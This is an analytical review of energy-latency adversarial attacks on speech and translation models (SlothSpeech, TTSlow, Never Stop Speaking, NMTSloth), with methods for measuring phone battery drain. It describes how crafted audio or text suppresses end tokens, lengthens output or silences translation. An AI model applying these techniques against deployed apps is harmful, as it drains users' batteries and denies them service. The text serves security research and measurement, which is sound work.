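Encoding a recording, like reading a text before translating it, adds work that does not grow with the output. Whisper's encoder processes 30 seconds at a time and pads shorter recordings with silence, so a two-second message takes as long to encode as a 30-second one. Durmus and colleagues measured 612 milliseconds for this stage on a MacBook Pro, and 4.6 milliseconds for each decoder step on a chip of the same generation. The next table combines those two measurements with the token counts above. Its second row uses a retrained encoder that takes 218 milliseconds.

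| Encoder | 23 tokens | 43 tokens | 448 tokens | Factor from 23 to 448 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.72 s | 0.81 s | 2.67 s | 3.7 |
| Retrained | 0.32 s | 0.42 s | 2.28 s | 7.0 |

On this estimate, SlothSpeech's average effect on Whisper would add about a tenth of a second. Generating output up to the cap would add about two seconds with either encoder. The faster encoder nearly doubles the amplification factor, even though the user waits less in every case. An efficient voice app can therefore look more vulnerable when the attack's effect is measured as a ratio.

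### When Whisper tries again

These estimates assume that Whisper decodes each recording once, but its standard software can decode the same 30 seconds of audio up to six times. It first runs a beam search over five candidates. If the average log probability of the tokens is below −1, or the text compresses by a factor of more than 2.4, the software rejects the transcript and tries again at a higher temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. The temperature rises from 0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.2.

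The compression check is there to catch repeated text, which compresses well. The GDELT Project, which tested Whisper on a news broadcast, quotes Whisper's makers as saying that repeat loops are the most common failure and probably trigger a retry. A crafted recording that makes Whisper loop would then cause one long attempt and at least part of another. If all six attempts ran to 448 tokens, the decoder would take 2,688 steps, about 117 times as many as for a 23-token transcript. The encoder would run only once, because the R version reuses its output. Based on Durmus and colleagues' times for the original encoder, the recording would take about 13 seconds instead of 0.7, not counting the extra work of tracking several candidates.

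This is a theoretical worst case. Higher temperatures make loops less likely, so a later attempt will often end normally. SlothSpeech's description mentions no retries, and the slowest Whisper run took 6.0 seconds, about as long as a single pass of 441 tokens at 13 milliseconds each. The checks are also unreliable. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) reports that a classifier trained to recognise invented text from Whisper's three confidence values reached an F1 score of only 23.6 percent (a perfect detector would score 100). The transcript of a crafted recording might therefore pass the checks and avoid the retries, or fail them and cause several.

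When the GDELT Project switched the retries off, repeated text replaced more than half of the broadcast. Developers don't always have a choice. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a widely used program for running models, doesn't offer the thresholds that trigger a retry.

### Text that takes too long to read aloud

In speech synthesis, the input is text and the output is sound, the reverse of speech recognition. In *TTSlow*, Gao, Chen and colleagues attacked two kinds of text-to-speech model. SpeechT5 generates speech step by step and stops when it predicts a stop token. VITS generates all the speech in parallel, after a duration predictor has estimated how long each piece of text should last. Generating in parallel doesn't protect VITS, because an attacker can push the predicted length upward. A CTC model for speech recognition is protected because it produces a fixed number of outputs per second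 of audio.

The attack lowers SpeechT5's probability of stopping and raises the sum of VITS's predicted durations. For both models, an attacker can alter the text or the speaker embedding, the list of numbers that specifies which voice to imitate. The text attack replaces 5 percent of the characters with other characters or with lookalikes from other alphabets, which a reader can hardly distinguish from the originals. It uses the gradient to generate 100 candidates of each type and carries the best three into the next round.

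The factors below compare the average length of the crafted speech with that of what the paper calls clean speech. For the voice attack, each model's factor comes from whichever of the two norms worked better on that model.

| Model | Altered input | LJ Speech | LibriSpeech | English dialects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechT5 | text | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| SpeechT5 | voice | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| VITS | text | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
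| VITS | voice | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.3 |

Someone who sends a message to a phone controls its text but normally not the voice that reads it aloud, so the text rows apply to that case. The largest factors require control of the speaker embedding.

The clean lengths used as the baseline are identical for SpeechT5 and VITS. Two different models are unlikely to produce identical lengths, so these are probably the lengths of the original human recordings. With unaltered text and a slightly randomised voice, SpeechT5 produced speech 15 to 28 percent shorter than this baseline. Compared with that output, the text attack made SpeechT5's speech about 2 times as long, and the voice attack made it 4.5 to 4.9 times as long.

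Gao and colleagues report an average success rate of 90 percent, but they count a success whenever the speech is at least 20 percent longer than the clean version. Random character changes alone met that standard on 80 percent of the LJ Speech sentences with SpeechT5.

The paper measured energy use only for SpeechT5 on LJ Speech, using an Nvidia A40 server graphics card. It shows the results as smoothed curves without averages, so they don't give a reliable estimate of how many times more energy the attacks used. The curves for the attacks are clearly shifted towards higher energy than those for ordinary speech. The energy scales extend to 1,600 joules for the voice attack and 1,200 for the text attack. These figures cannot be converted into a share of a phone's battery, because an A40 can draw up to 300 watts, about thirty times as much as the phones that Huang and colleagues tested.

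A listener would probably notice the attack. Gao and colleagues had Gemini, Google's multimodal model, transcribe several versions of one sentence and rate each from 0 to 10 for intelligibility. The clean recording scored 9, the version with altered text scored 3, and the two with an altered voice scored 2 and 5. The crafted speech contained noise and repeated phrases. But someone who can't see the screen may have to listen to some of it before realizing something is wrong.

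### Voice assistants that go on in silence

Audio language models take in speech and answer in speech, without a separate transcript in between. In *Never Stop Speaking*, Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) attacked three of them, including LFM2.5-Audio, a 1.5-billion-parameter model built for fast conversation. They added noise only where the recording contains a voice, over 200 rounds per recording.

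| Model | Ordinary tokens | Crafted tokens | Reached the cap of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-Audio | 198 | 942 | 87% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 214 | 920 | 84% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 187 | 913 | 83% |

The lengths grew four- to fivefold, close to the maximum the cap allowed. Cheng and colleagues set the cap at 1,024 because their computing resources were limited, so a product with a higher cap could be affected more.

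Their loss has four parts. One suppresses the end token, with more weight on later steps, where it is more likely. Another favours the most probable other tokens, and a third keeps the meaning of the recording close to the original. The fourth aims to increase the expected length of the answer:

*E*[*L*] = Σₜ *t* × *pₜ* × (1 − *p*₁) × … × (1 − *pₜ*₋₁)

where *pₜ* is the probability of stopping at step *t*. The formula omits the case in which the model never stops before the cap. If every *pₜ* were zero, the expected length would come out as zero instead of 1,024. The error apparently did little harm, because the attack hardly depends on this part. Without it, the success rate on one model fell from 84 to 79 percent. Without the part that suppresses the end token, it fell to 12 percent.

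The extra output was mostly silence. The words of the answer stayed nearly the same, and ChatGPT, used as a judge, rated their quality 4.75 out of 5. A user might hear a normal reply and not realise that the model was still computing, whereas runaway output in text translation is visible on the screen.

Cheng and colleagues found that graphics memory use rose from 8.9 to 10.8 gigabytes on LFM2.5-Audio, but they did not measure energy use or test the attack on a phone. Their attack requires access to the model's internals, and recordings crafted for one model worked on another only 7 to 13 percent of the time. MP3 compression also weakened the attack by discarding the fine detail that carries the alteration. Many voice messages are compressed before they reach a phone, but an attacker could account for that when crafting the recording.

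### How extra length travels down a chain

A translation app can use three models in sequence. A recogniser turns speech into text, a translator translates the text, and a synthesiser turns the translation into speech. *When Translators Refuse to Translate* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the traditional design and notes that it has high latency and passes errors from one model to the next. Extra length is passed on in the same way. If the recogniser produces too much text, the translator has more to process and normally produces a longer translation, so the synthesiser has to generate more speech, even if both later models are working correctly.

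A spoken sentence of 22 tokens might take seven seconds to read aloud. At that rate, if a crafted recording makes the recogniser write 1,001 tokens, as Speech2Text did, and the translation is equally long, reading it aloud would take more than five minutes. A translator capped at 200 tokens would cut that to about one minute. Caps on the later models therefore limit the extra work, but they can't prevent what the recogniser has already done. Software that splits a long transcript into sentences and translates each separately would avoid the translator's cap and pass the extra text on to be read aloud.

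An attacker has fewer options when speech passes through a recogniser before reaching a translator. NMTSloth's odd spellings, such as "Miya-zawa", exist only in writing, and the recogniser would normally replace them with ordinary ones. The sound has to either delay the recogniser itself or make it write words that delay the translator. SlothSpeech and TTSlow each attacked a single model, so the effect on a whole chain is an inference from how the parts work. Live translation also adds time-outs, which can stop a stage that runs too long.

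Newer systems translate speech with a single model. Its decoder generates text or short units of sound that a final component turns into speech. These systems don't pass a transcript from one model to another, but if the end token comes late, the decoder still generates extra units, which become extra audio.

### Denying a translation without extra work

Wu and colleagues attacked a speech translation model, Seamless M4T v2 Large, without making it work longer. Their altered recordings cause it to repeat the speech in the original language instead of translating it. The model receives a token that names the target language, but it has also learned to transcribe, and it gives the original words a fairly high probability even when the task is translation. A slight alteration is therefore enough to make it transcribe. With a maximum change of 0.001, the attack succeeded 87.5 percent of the time.

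More conventional attacks did less damage. When Wu and colleagues forced the first word of the translation to change, the rest usually remained understandable. They also made a one-second sound that an attacker can append to any recording without knowing what it contains. It stopped the translation in 79 percent of cases, and they got the method to work with sound played through the air.

A transcript in the original language is usually about as long as the translation would have been, so this attack should use little extra time or energy. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) describes a sound segment that makes speech language models output nothing. It reports success rates above 95 percent for its general attacks, and some variants silence the model only for speakers of a chosen gender or language. A silenced model stops early and probably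 uses less energy than usual, so neither an output cap nor a battery monitor would detect the missing translation.

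## How is the energy of a model running on a phone measured?

Most of the energy figures so far come from servers, whose processors have built-in energy counters. A phone's battery powers the screen, the radios and every other app as well as the model, and Android gives ordinary apps only coarse readings, partly to protect privacy. Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues explain in *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) that a detailed record of power use can reveal what a user is doing or even expose cryptographic keys. Researchers therefore choose among imperfect methods, from reading the battery percentage on the screen to replacing the battery with a laboratory meter.

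### Battery percentage

The easiest method is to note the battery percentage before and after running the model many times. The percentage comes from the fuel gauge, a chip that estimates the battery's charge, current and voltage. According to *Sesame* (2010), some gauges infer the remaining charge from voltage and temperature, using a built-in model of the battery. Others measure the current and add up the charge that has flowed out, which is much better for measuring energy.

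Android reports battery level as a whole-number percentage. One percent of a 3,500 mAh battery is about 485 joules, so a translation that uses 180 joules may not change the displayed level. The energy in one percent also depends on the battery's capacity, which shrinks with age, so the same translation uses a larger percentage of an old battery than of a new one.

Some gauges keep a finer value internally. The Nexus 5 phone's gauge has steps of 1/256 of a percent, according to the Android Open Source Project. Each step would be about 2 joules on a 3,500 mAh battery. But this gauge doesn't measure current, so its value is only an estimate despite the small steps.

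### Battery Historian

Google's Battery Historian turns a phone's battery log into a chart. The official Android Developers guide, *Profile battery usage with Batterystats and Battery Historian*, warns that the chart's coloured bars show when a component was active, not how much energy it used.

The tool also estimates each app's consumption from how long the app uses each component, according to *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023). If a component uses 100 mAh in 20 minutes and an app occupies it for 10 of them, the app's share is 50 mAh. This method ignores whether the app worked the component harder than other apps did, and Wang and colleagues warn of considerable errors.

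A third output is the discharge rate, which changes in steps. On one phone, Wang and colleagues recorded rates of 35.96, 39.96, 44.95 and 51.37 percent per hour, almost exactly one percent every 100, 90, 80 and 70 seconds. The steps apparently arise because the tool times how long the battery takes to lose one percent, and the phone updates its battery level only about every ten seconds. On their second phone, most of the times per percent are close to multiples of 10.24 seconds.

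Neighbouring steps in the rate are 11 to 14 percent apart, so a real increase of 5 percent could appear as no change or as an increase of 11 percent. In the same study, Battery Historian and the fuel gauge gave different figures for the extra energy the attack used.

### Current and voltage from the fuel gauge

An app can read the fuel gauge more directly through BatteryManager, an Android programming interface. Multiplying current by voltage gives power. If *Pₙ* is the power at time *tₙ*, the energy is approximately

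*E* = Σₙ ½ (*Pₙ* + *Pₙ*₊₁) × (*tₙ*₊₁ − *tₙ*)

Ehsani and colleagues used this formula on a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, taking a reading every 100 milliseconds. They also left the phone idle for two hours, with the screen on, and subtracted its average idle power from every reading. The remainder is the net power, an estimate of the power the model added.

Reading a battery gauge more often than it updates provides no new data. The Nexus 6 and Nexus 9 update their measurement of current every 0.18 seconds, but the Nexus 10 updates only every 3.5 seconds. *BatteryLab* (2022), which describes a platform for testing phone batteries, found that software readings changed only every 30 seconds on all its Android devices. A translation that takes one second could start and finish between two such updates.

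The gauge's running totals can also be inaccurate. On the Nexus 6, the basic charge counter moves in steps of 0.5 mAh, or about 6.7 joules. The energy counter multiplies charge by a fixed 3.7 volts, so its result is 14 percent too low if the battery is actually at 4.3 volts.

For the Maxim MAX17050, the gauge in the Nexus 6 and 9, the Android Open Source Project estimates an error of one percent from the chip, one percent from the resistor used to sense the current, and a fixed 1.5 milliamperes. These errors add up to 2.75 percent at 200 milliamperes and 5 percent at 50 milliamperes, though the documentation gives 7 percent for the latter. A phone using 9 watts draws more than 2,000 milliamperes, so the fixed error hardly matters and the total should be about 2 percent.

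Actual errors can be larger. In *Validation of Internal Meters of Mobile Android Devices*, Bokhari, Xia and colleagues (2017) connected an external meter between the battery and the rest of the device and compared its readings with the internal meter's. The table shows how far the internal energy figure was from the external one.

| Test | Nexus 9 | Nexus 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Screen on | −10% | +17% |
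| Screen off | −9% | +13% |
| Wi-Fi download | −8% | +2% |
| 4G download | −9% | +2% |

The two devices have the same gauge chip, but one read low and the other high. Part of the Nexus 6's error may come from the researchers' conversion. They believed that the phone did not provide energy readings directly, so they multiplied its readings by the voltage.

A measurement error that is always the same percentage cancels out in a ratio. On the Nexus 9, both meters showed that the screen-on test used 5.3 times as much energy as the screen-off test. On the Nexus 6, where the error varied, the Wi-Fi test used 2.4 times as much as the screen-on test by the internal meter and 2.8 times by the external one. The error is more likely to cancel when comparing crafted and ordinary inputs, because the same model runs at similar power on both.

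Bokhari and colleagues also found that the internal readings were very noisy over short periods but stable over tens of seconds, so a tester should run short sentences in batches.

### Power rails and external meters

Some phones have sensors on the supply lines, or rails, that feed groups of components. Android Developers' *Power Profiler* lists rails for three types of processor core, the graphics processor, memory, the display and several radios, with readings available on Google's Pixel 6 and later Pixels. These sensors measure power after it has left the battery. According to Perfetto's *Power data sources*, charging therefore doesn't affect them, whereas a fuel gauge on a phone plugged into a computer usually shows charge flowing in.

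Power rail readings can show whether extra energy went to the processor or to memory. But they cover the whole device rather than one app, and the total depends on which rails the tester includes. Jain and Dbeis (2024), in *How to effectively A/B test power consumption for your Android app’s features*, compared a 4K video on an app's home screen with a smaller version. The Wi-Fi, processor and memory rails drew 1,352 milliwatts with the 4K video and 741 with the smaller one, a saving of 45 percent. If the display and other parts drew another watt in both cases, the saving for the whole phone would be only 26 percent. Android's published list also has no rail for a neural accelerator, so a total from the listed rails could miss much of the energy used by a model that runs on one.

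An external power meter gives the most detailed readings. In *On the Energy Footprint of Mobile Testing Frameworks* (2019), the researchers removed the phone's battery, powered the phone at a constant 3.8 volts and took 5,000 samples per second. At that rate, a meter takes 250 samples during a 0.05-second decoding step. The phone may not run without the battery's temperature and charge signals, so the Android Open Source Project's *Measure component power* suggests using a fake battery that imitates them.

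Researchers usually treat a meter that powers the phone in place of its battery as the reference. However, Ehsani and colleagues point out that replacing the battery changes how the phone heats up. The meter measures the phone's consumption precisely, but its constant supply leaves out the energy that a real battery loses as heat in its internal resistance. This resistance rises with age, so an old battery may drain faster than the meter's reading suggests.

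### Server counters, simulators and step counts

On computers with Intel processors, software can read energy estimates from RAPL, a set of counters in the processor. *Small Changes, Big Impacts* (2020) cites earlier work that found these estimates precise, but notes that they are of little use on phones and tablets. NVML, Nvidia's management library, reports the power of Nvidia graphics cards. Neither covers a phone's processor, screen or battery, so joules measured on a server can't be converted directly into a percentage of a phone's charge.

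A chip simulator adds up the energy that a model's operations would use on a particular chip design. Wang and colleagues used one that compares energy use with and without skipping multiplications by zero. Their result applies to a phone only if the phone's chip also saves energy by skipping those multiplications.

Counting decoding steps requires no meter, and anyone who runs the same model with the same settings should get nearly the same count on any hardware. But energy use is not exactly proportional to the count. In Chen and colleagues' server tests of the Helsinki translator, energy use rose faster than the count on one processor and more slowly on the other.

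To estimate battery drain, a tester needs to measure the number of steps the model takes, the energy those steps use on that particular phone, and the energy the phone's battery can deliver in its present condition.

### Comparing crafted and ordinary inputs

Gu and colleagues define the amplification factor for any cost *M*, such as decoding steps, time or energy:

*AF* = *M*(crafted input) / median of *M*(matched ordinary inputs)

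If the crafted input comes from a known seed input, the seed's own measurement replaces the median. One attack can have a different factor for each quantity measured, so a factor is ambiguous unless the quantity is named.

Matched inputs run on the same hardware and model, with the same decoding settings, batch size and number of simultaneous requests. They should also involve the same kind of task and have a similar normal length. Gu and colleagues warn against choosing ordinary inputs by the crafted input's output length or running time. If a crafted sentence produces 500 tokens, comparing it with ordinary sentences that also produce 500 would hide the attack's effect. The comparison should be with the seed sentence's output.

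Another of their rules is that measuring how well an attack works in general requires many different pairs of seed and crafted inputs. Running one crafted sentence 30 times shows only how much the measurement varies for that sentence. Gu and colleagues write that published studies frequently break these rules.

A factor can be misleading when its denominator is small. The Helsinki model's factor of 128, for example, came from a translation that was normally only four tokens long. Chen and colleagues report a factor of more than 30 for T5 on a phone, but how much charge a user loses also depends on how much energy the model ordinarily uses. Gu and colleagues recommend stating very small denominators explicitly.

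### What else changes the reading

The screen can use a noticeable share of the energy. In an example from the Android Open Source Project, a device draws 200 milliamperes with the screen off and 300 with it on at minimum brightness, so the screen adds about 0.4 watts. On some displays, the colours shown also affect energy use. Turning the screen off removes this load but may let the phone slow its processor or suspend. Ehsani and colleagues therefore kept it on at minimum brightness, while Paul and Kourtellis (2023), in *Sponge ML Model Attacks of Mobile Apps*, tested with it off. Either setting can work if both inputs run under the same conditions.

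Radios scan and transmit at irregular times, so the Android Open Source Project recommends measuring in airplane mode. A USB cable can feed current into the phone and lower the reading at the battery. To avoid that, Ehsani and colleagues controlled their phone over Wi-Fi, which meant leaving the Wi-Fi radio on. They also isolated background work such as Google Play services and automatic bug reports.

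The battery's condition also affects the measurement. Its voltage falls as it empties, and an old battery's voltage drops more under load than a new one's. Ehsani and colleagues kept the charge between 80 and 100 percent so that different models ran under similar electrical conditions.

Heat is harder to control because running the model produces it. When Wang and colleagues tested an unaltered image model on a phone with a Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 processor, power averaged 9.3 watts over the first ten rounds and 6.3 watts afterwards. If the later figures cover the other 90 of the 100 rounds, each later round took 27 percent longer but used about 14 percent less energy. Ehsani and colleagues warn that throttling can increase total energy, as it did for Shumailov and colleagues. Judging by Wang and colleagues' figures, it can also reduce total energy, perhaps because a processor is more efficient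 at lower speed. In either case, a tester who runs all the ordinary inputs before the crafted ones may mistake the effect of heat for that of the attack.

Idle power can make an attack's effect on energy use look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose a phone draws 1 watt when idle, and running a translation model adds 8 watts for 1 second on an ordinary sentence and 20 seconds on a crafted one. While the model runs, the phone uses 9 joules for the ordinary sentence and 180 for the crafted one, so the attack multiplies the energy used for the translation by 20. Over a full minute each, the totals are 68 and 220 joules, so the attack multiplies the phone's energy use for that minute by 3.2.

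Of the 180 joules in the first case, 20 are idle energy. Someone who would have used the phone for those 20 seconds anyway loses only the 160 joules the model added, but someone who keeps the screen on just to wait for the translation loses all 180.

### A sound test

These points lead to a procedure that works on an ordinary phone:

1. Choose many seed inputs and make one crafted input from each. Use the output cap of the actual app. Ehsani and colleagues capped output at 100 tokens to compare models fairly, but a test of crafted inputs with such a cap could hide most of the extra output.
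2. Turn on airplane mode, close other apps, set the screen to minimum brightness and unplug the cable. Measure idle power in this state.
3. Run the model once as a warm-up. Then alternate ordinary and crafted inputs, starting each run at a similar charge and temperature. Ehsani and colleagues waited 200 seconds between runs to let the phone cool.
4. Mark the start and end of each run, and record the steps, time, current, voltage and temperature. Run short sentences in batches that last tens of seconds.
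5. Repeat the measurements. Ehsani and colleagues used 30 runs per condition, Paul and Kourtellis 20, and *How Do Prompt Variations Affect Energy Consumption in On-Device LLMs?* three.
6. Give the ordinary and crafted energy in joules, with and without idle power, alongside the amplification factor and its variation across pairs.
7. Finally, run the inputs continuously with thermal throttling on, as a user's phone would. Tao, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Keyword Matters*, disabled throttling and fixed the processor's speed, which makes runs easier to compare but less like everyday use.

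### How many sentences does a percentage need?

Suppose an ordinary sentence uses 2 joules and its crafted version uses 7, a factor of 3.5. At 485 joules per percent of battery, a tester has to run 97 sentences of each kind before the totals differ by one percentage point. The ordinary batch then uses 0.4 percent of the battery, so the display falls by 0 or 1 percentage points. The crafted batch uses 1.4 percent, so the display falls by 1 or 2. The apparent factor is therefore 1, 2 or undefined instead of 3.5, depending on how close the display was to changing when each batch began.

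Each displayed drop in battery level can be off by almost one percentage point in either direction, so the difference between two drops can be off by almost two. A difference is certain to show only if it is at least two points, and it must be at least 20 points to keep the rounding error below 10 percent. The table shows how many sentences of each kind this requires.

| Extra energy per crafted sentence | For 1 point | For 2 points | For 20 points |
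|---|---|---|---|
| 2 J | 243 | 485 | 4,850 |
| 5 J | 97 | 194 | 1,940 |
| 10 J | 49 | 97 | 970 |

With the 5-joule difference per sentence and a phone drawing 9 watts, 1,940 crafted sentences would take 25 minutes and use 28 percent of the battery, while the same number of ordinary sentences would take 7 minutes and use 8 percent. The crafted batch would therefore have much more time to heat the phone. If 1 of the 9 watts is idle power, the extra running time would also account for 2.2 of the 20 percentage points between the batches. Pausing for 200 seconds after every sentence to let the phone cool would add a larger error, because each pause would use 200 joules at idle, forty times the difference being measured.

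It works better to count the sentences processed between two changes in the displayed battery percentage. The tester starts counting when the display changes to 90 percent and stops when it changes to 80. That tenth of the battery holds 4,850 joules, enough for about 2,425 ordinary sentences or 693 crafted ones, and dividing the first count by the second gives the correct energy ratio of 3.5. Both runs last about nine minutes, so heat and idle power affect them almost equally. If the display updates every ten seconds, the delay changes each count by at most about 2 percent.

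On a phone whose battery gauge updates often enough, using current and voltage readings shortens the test further. A batch of 100 sentences would take 22 seconds with ordinary inputs and 78 seconds with crafted ones. Both are long enough for the readings to settle by Bokhari and colleagues' standard. The phone could cool down between batches.

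## How much battery did a crafted sentence use on a real phone?

On a Samsung Galaxy S9+, a crafted sentence used about 0.1 percent of the battery each time the phone translated it. Chen and colleagues ran Google's T5 translator on the phone to test how one of NMTSloth's edits affected the battery. Translating the crafted sentence 300 times used 30 percent of the charge, while translating the ordinary sentence 300 times used less than 1 percent. They therefore report in their abstract that crafted inputs drain more than 30 times as much battery power as normal ones.

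The drain of 0.1 percent per sentence follows from the result. The factor of 30 is harder to accept because it is higher than both the team's server results for T5 and what extra decoding steps are likely to explain.

### One sentence on one phone

The phone had 6 gigabytes of memory and a 3,500 mAh battery. The seed was a 29-word sentence about soldiers and marines fighting in Iraq's Anbar province. It came from the same collection as the seeds for the T5 server tests. NMTSloth inserted an opening bracket before the word "size", in a phrase comparing the province with Louisiana.

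Chen and colleagues say they inserted only one character, but the crafted sentence in the paper also has a second "of" after "size of". The extra word comes right after a line break in their table, so it may be a typesetting error. If the sentence the phone translated included it, the edit was one character and one word.

Chen and colleagues give the drain "after 300 iterations", where an iteration must be a complete translation. Elsewhere in the paper, an iteration can mean a single decoding step, but 300 steps would make up only a few translations at most. Each step would also have used almost 50 joules, enough to run a phone at 9 watts for more than five seconds.

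Feng and colleagues describe the test again in the extended version of the paper. The phone, sentence, edit and percentages are the same, including the extra "of", so the two papers together contain only one phone measurement. They report no phone test of the added models or the black-box search. They averaged their server measurements over three runs but don't mention repeating the phone test.

### From percentages to joules

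The papers give only percentages. At an assumed 3.85 volts, the full battery holds about 48,500 joules, which allows this calculation:

crafted sentence: 30% × 48,500 J ÷ 300 = 48.5 J per translation

ordinary sentence: less than 1% × 48,500 J ÷ 300 = less than 1.6 J per translation

Translating the crafted sentence ten times would use one percent of the charge, and translating it about a thousand times would empty the battery. Emptying it with the ordinary sentence would take more than 30,000 translations.

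The percentage of battery used per sentence is more reliable than the estimate in joules. If the phone displayed whole percentages, a drop of 30 points could really have been anything between 29 and 31, which barely changes the result. But the energy estimate depends on the battery's voltage and condition. At 4.3 volts, closer to the voltage of a full battery, each crafted translation would have used 54 joules. The S9+ went on sale in 2018, four years before the paper appeared, so the battery may have lost capacity. With 80 percent of its original capacity left, it would have supplied 39 joules per translation at 3.85 volts.

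### How long did the test take?

Neither paper gives the duration, so any estimate has to assume how much power the phone drew. In nextpit's *Galaxy S9 and S9+ battery test*, the smaller Galaxy S9, with a 3,000 mAh battery, lasted 7 hours and 15 minutes in PCMark, a benchmark that imitates everyday use. If the benchmark used the whole battery, the phone drew about 1.6 watts on average. That is a lower limit, because a phone that runs a translation model without a break should draw more. The newer phones that Huang and colleagues tested drew 8 to 10 watts with a much larger model, so the S9+ probably drew an amount in between.

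| Assumed power | 300 crafted translations | One crafted translation | One ordinary translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 W | 2 h 32 min | 30 s | under 1.0 s |
| 3 W | 81 min | 16 s | under 0.54 s |
| 5 W | 49 min | 9.7 s | under 0.32 s |
| 9 W | 27 min | 5.4 s | under 0.18 s |

At 5 watts, translating the crafted sentence would have taken almost ten seconds. Based on the first row, that one translation used about as much charge as half a minute of everyday use.

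The last column can be used to check the result for the ordinary sentence. To use less than 1 percent of the battery at 5 watts, the phone had to finish each translation in under a third of a second, or about 11 milliseconds per token if the translation had 29 tokens. This is fast for a phone from 2018, though perhaps possible with the smallest T5 model, which Chen and colleagues used on the server. They don't say which size they put on the phone. Timing the 300 ordinary translations would have shown whether the phone was that fast.

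### Is "more than 30 times" plausible?

On the server's CPU, inserting one character multiplied T5's energy use by 2.9 on average. The highest factor was 18.5 with white-box access and 26 with black-box access. The phone's factor is more than ten times the server average and exceeds the highest server result.

Rounding mostly makes the reported factor too low. If the crafted sentence used 30 percent of the battery, the factor is 33 if the ordinary sentence used 0.9 percent, 60 if it used 0.5 percent, and 150 if it used 0.2 percent. "More than 30" is a lower bound, and rounding of the 30-point drop could reduce it only to 29. The bound could be seriously wrong if the display lagged behind the battery's true charge. Some phones keep showing 100 percent for a while after being unplugged, and a short run of ordinary translations might fit into that period. The papers do not give the charge at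 which each run began.

### What extra decoding steps can explain

A translation of a 29-word sentence would normally have at least 29 tokens. From that length, the translation could grow at most 6.9-fold under T5's listed cap of 200 tokens, 10-fold under the audit's cap of 300, and 4-fold under the cap of 115 that the server results suggest. Energy use should grow somewhat less, because the encoder processes almost the same sentence in both cases.

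The ordinary run should have used about 3 to 4 percent of the battery if the crafted run used 30 percent and took 7 to 10 times as many steps. A phone that displays its battery level in whole percentages would normally show a drop of that size.

A higher cap on the phone could explain the gap. A 29-token translation would have to grow to 870 tokens for the steps alone to give a factor of 30. That is possible, since the audit found caps of up to 1,024, but neither paper states the cap on the phone. T5's ordinary translation could also have been much too short. Growing from 10 tokens to 300 also gives a factor of 30, but a 10-token translation would have left out most of the sentence. The papers don't print the two output texts, which would show whether either of these happened.

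### Recomputing earlier tokens

The phone software may also have done more work per step than the server software. A decoder normally stores its intermediate results for the tokens it has already produced, so that each new step has to process only the latest token. A simple adaptation of a model for a phone may leave this store out, because the app then doesn't have to pass the stored results from one step to the next. Without the store, the decoder processes one token in the first step, two in the second and *n* in the *n*th. The total is

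1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

which makes 435 for an output of 29 tokens and 20,100 for one of 200. The number of steps grows 6.9-fold, while the number of tokens processed grows 46-fold. The next table gives both factors for two possible lengths of the ordinary translation.

| Ordinary output | Crafted output | Factor for steps | Factor for tokens processed without a store |
|---|---|---|---|
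| 29 tokens | 115 tokens | 4.0 | 15 |
| 29 tokens | 200 tokens | 6.9 | 46 |
| 29 tokens | 300 tokens | 10 | 104 |
| 40 tokens | 115 tokens | 2.9 | 8.1 |
| 40 tokens | 200 tokens | 5.0 | 25 |
| 40 tokens | 300 tokens | 7.5 | 55 |

Without a store, the energy factor for the decoder should lie between the last two columns. Part of the work in each step doesn't depend on how many tokens the decoder processes, because the processor always has to fetch the model's values from memory. If this fixed part used as much energy as processing about ten tokens, lengthening the output from 29 tokens to 200 would multiply the decoder's energy use by 30. A larger fixed part would lower the factor. With a cap of 115 tokens, even this explanation doesn't account for the full increase in energy.

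Recomputation would also explain why the phone and server results differ. On the server, T5's CPU energy rose 2.9-fold for 2.7 times as many steps, which suggests that the server software stored earlier results instead of recomputing them. Recomputation on the phone needs the fewest unusual assumptions of the possible explanations, since it works with the published output cap of 200 and a translation of normal length. It is still a conjecture, because neither paper describes the phone's software. The app's code would show whether it stores earlier results and what output cap it sets.

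If recomputation is the cause, much of the factor of 30 comes from inefficient software. Under caps of 200 to 300, an app that saved earlier results instead of recomputing them would use perhaps seven to ten times as much energy on this crafted sentence as on the ordinary one.

### A selected sentence, heat and the screen

Chen and colleagues tested a single sentence and don't say how they chose it. If they picked one on which NMTSloth worked unusually well, that would explain why the phone's factor is far above the server average of 2.9, but it wouldn't explain a factor above what the output cap allows. The largest server factors came from short translations, which have the most room to grow, but this sentence is fairly long.

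Energy can rise faster than the number of steps in extreme cases. With white-box character edits to T5's input, CPU energy rose by a factor of up to 18.5 and steps by a factor of up to 10.5, though these maxima may come from different sentences. Together they imply that energy per step rose by a factor of about 1.8. If it rose by the same factor on the phone, the phone's energy factor would be 12 under a cap of 200 and 18 under a cap of 300.

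The crafted run lasted longer, so it probably heated the phone more. Google's *Get the most life from your Android device's battery* warns that a hot battery drains much faster, even when the phone is not in use, but gives no figure. Heat would have to more than quadruple the energy per step to turn a factor of 6.9 into 30, so it is unlikely to account for most of the gap. It may have raised or lowered the S9+ result, since heat can also reduce energy use, as it apparently did in Wang and colleagues' test. A temperature log or a second crafted run from a cool start would have helped measure its effect.

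The screen can't explain the gap either. If the translations take seven times as long, the screen also uses seven times as much energy. If it was on, it would have used some of the 48.5 joules, but the papers don't say whether it was, so its share can't be subtracted. If the phone drew 5 watts for 49 minutes and the screen took 0.4 watts of that, the screen used 2.4 of the 30 percentage points. A brighter screen would have used more.

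### What the papers leave out

Chen and colleagues don't report several other details that would affect how far the result applies to other phones: the age of the battery, whether the processor or the graphics chip ran the model, and what other apps were doing. They also don't say how they read the remaining charge. Without a second phone or a repeated run, the result has no margin of error, and one sentence can't give an average for T5.

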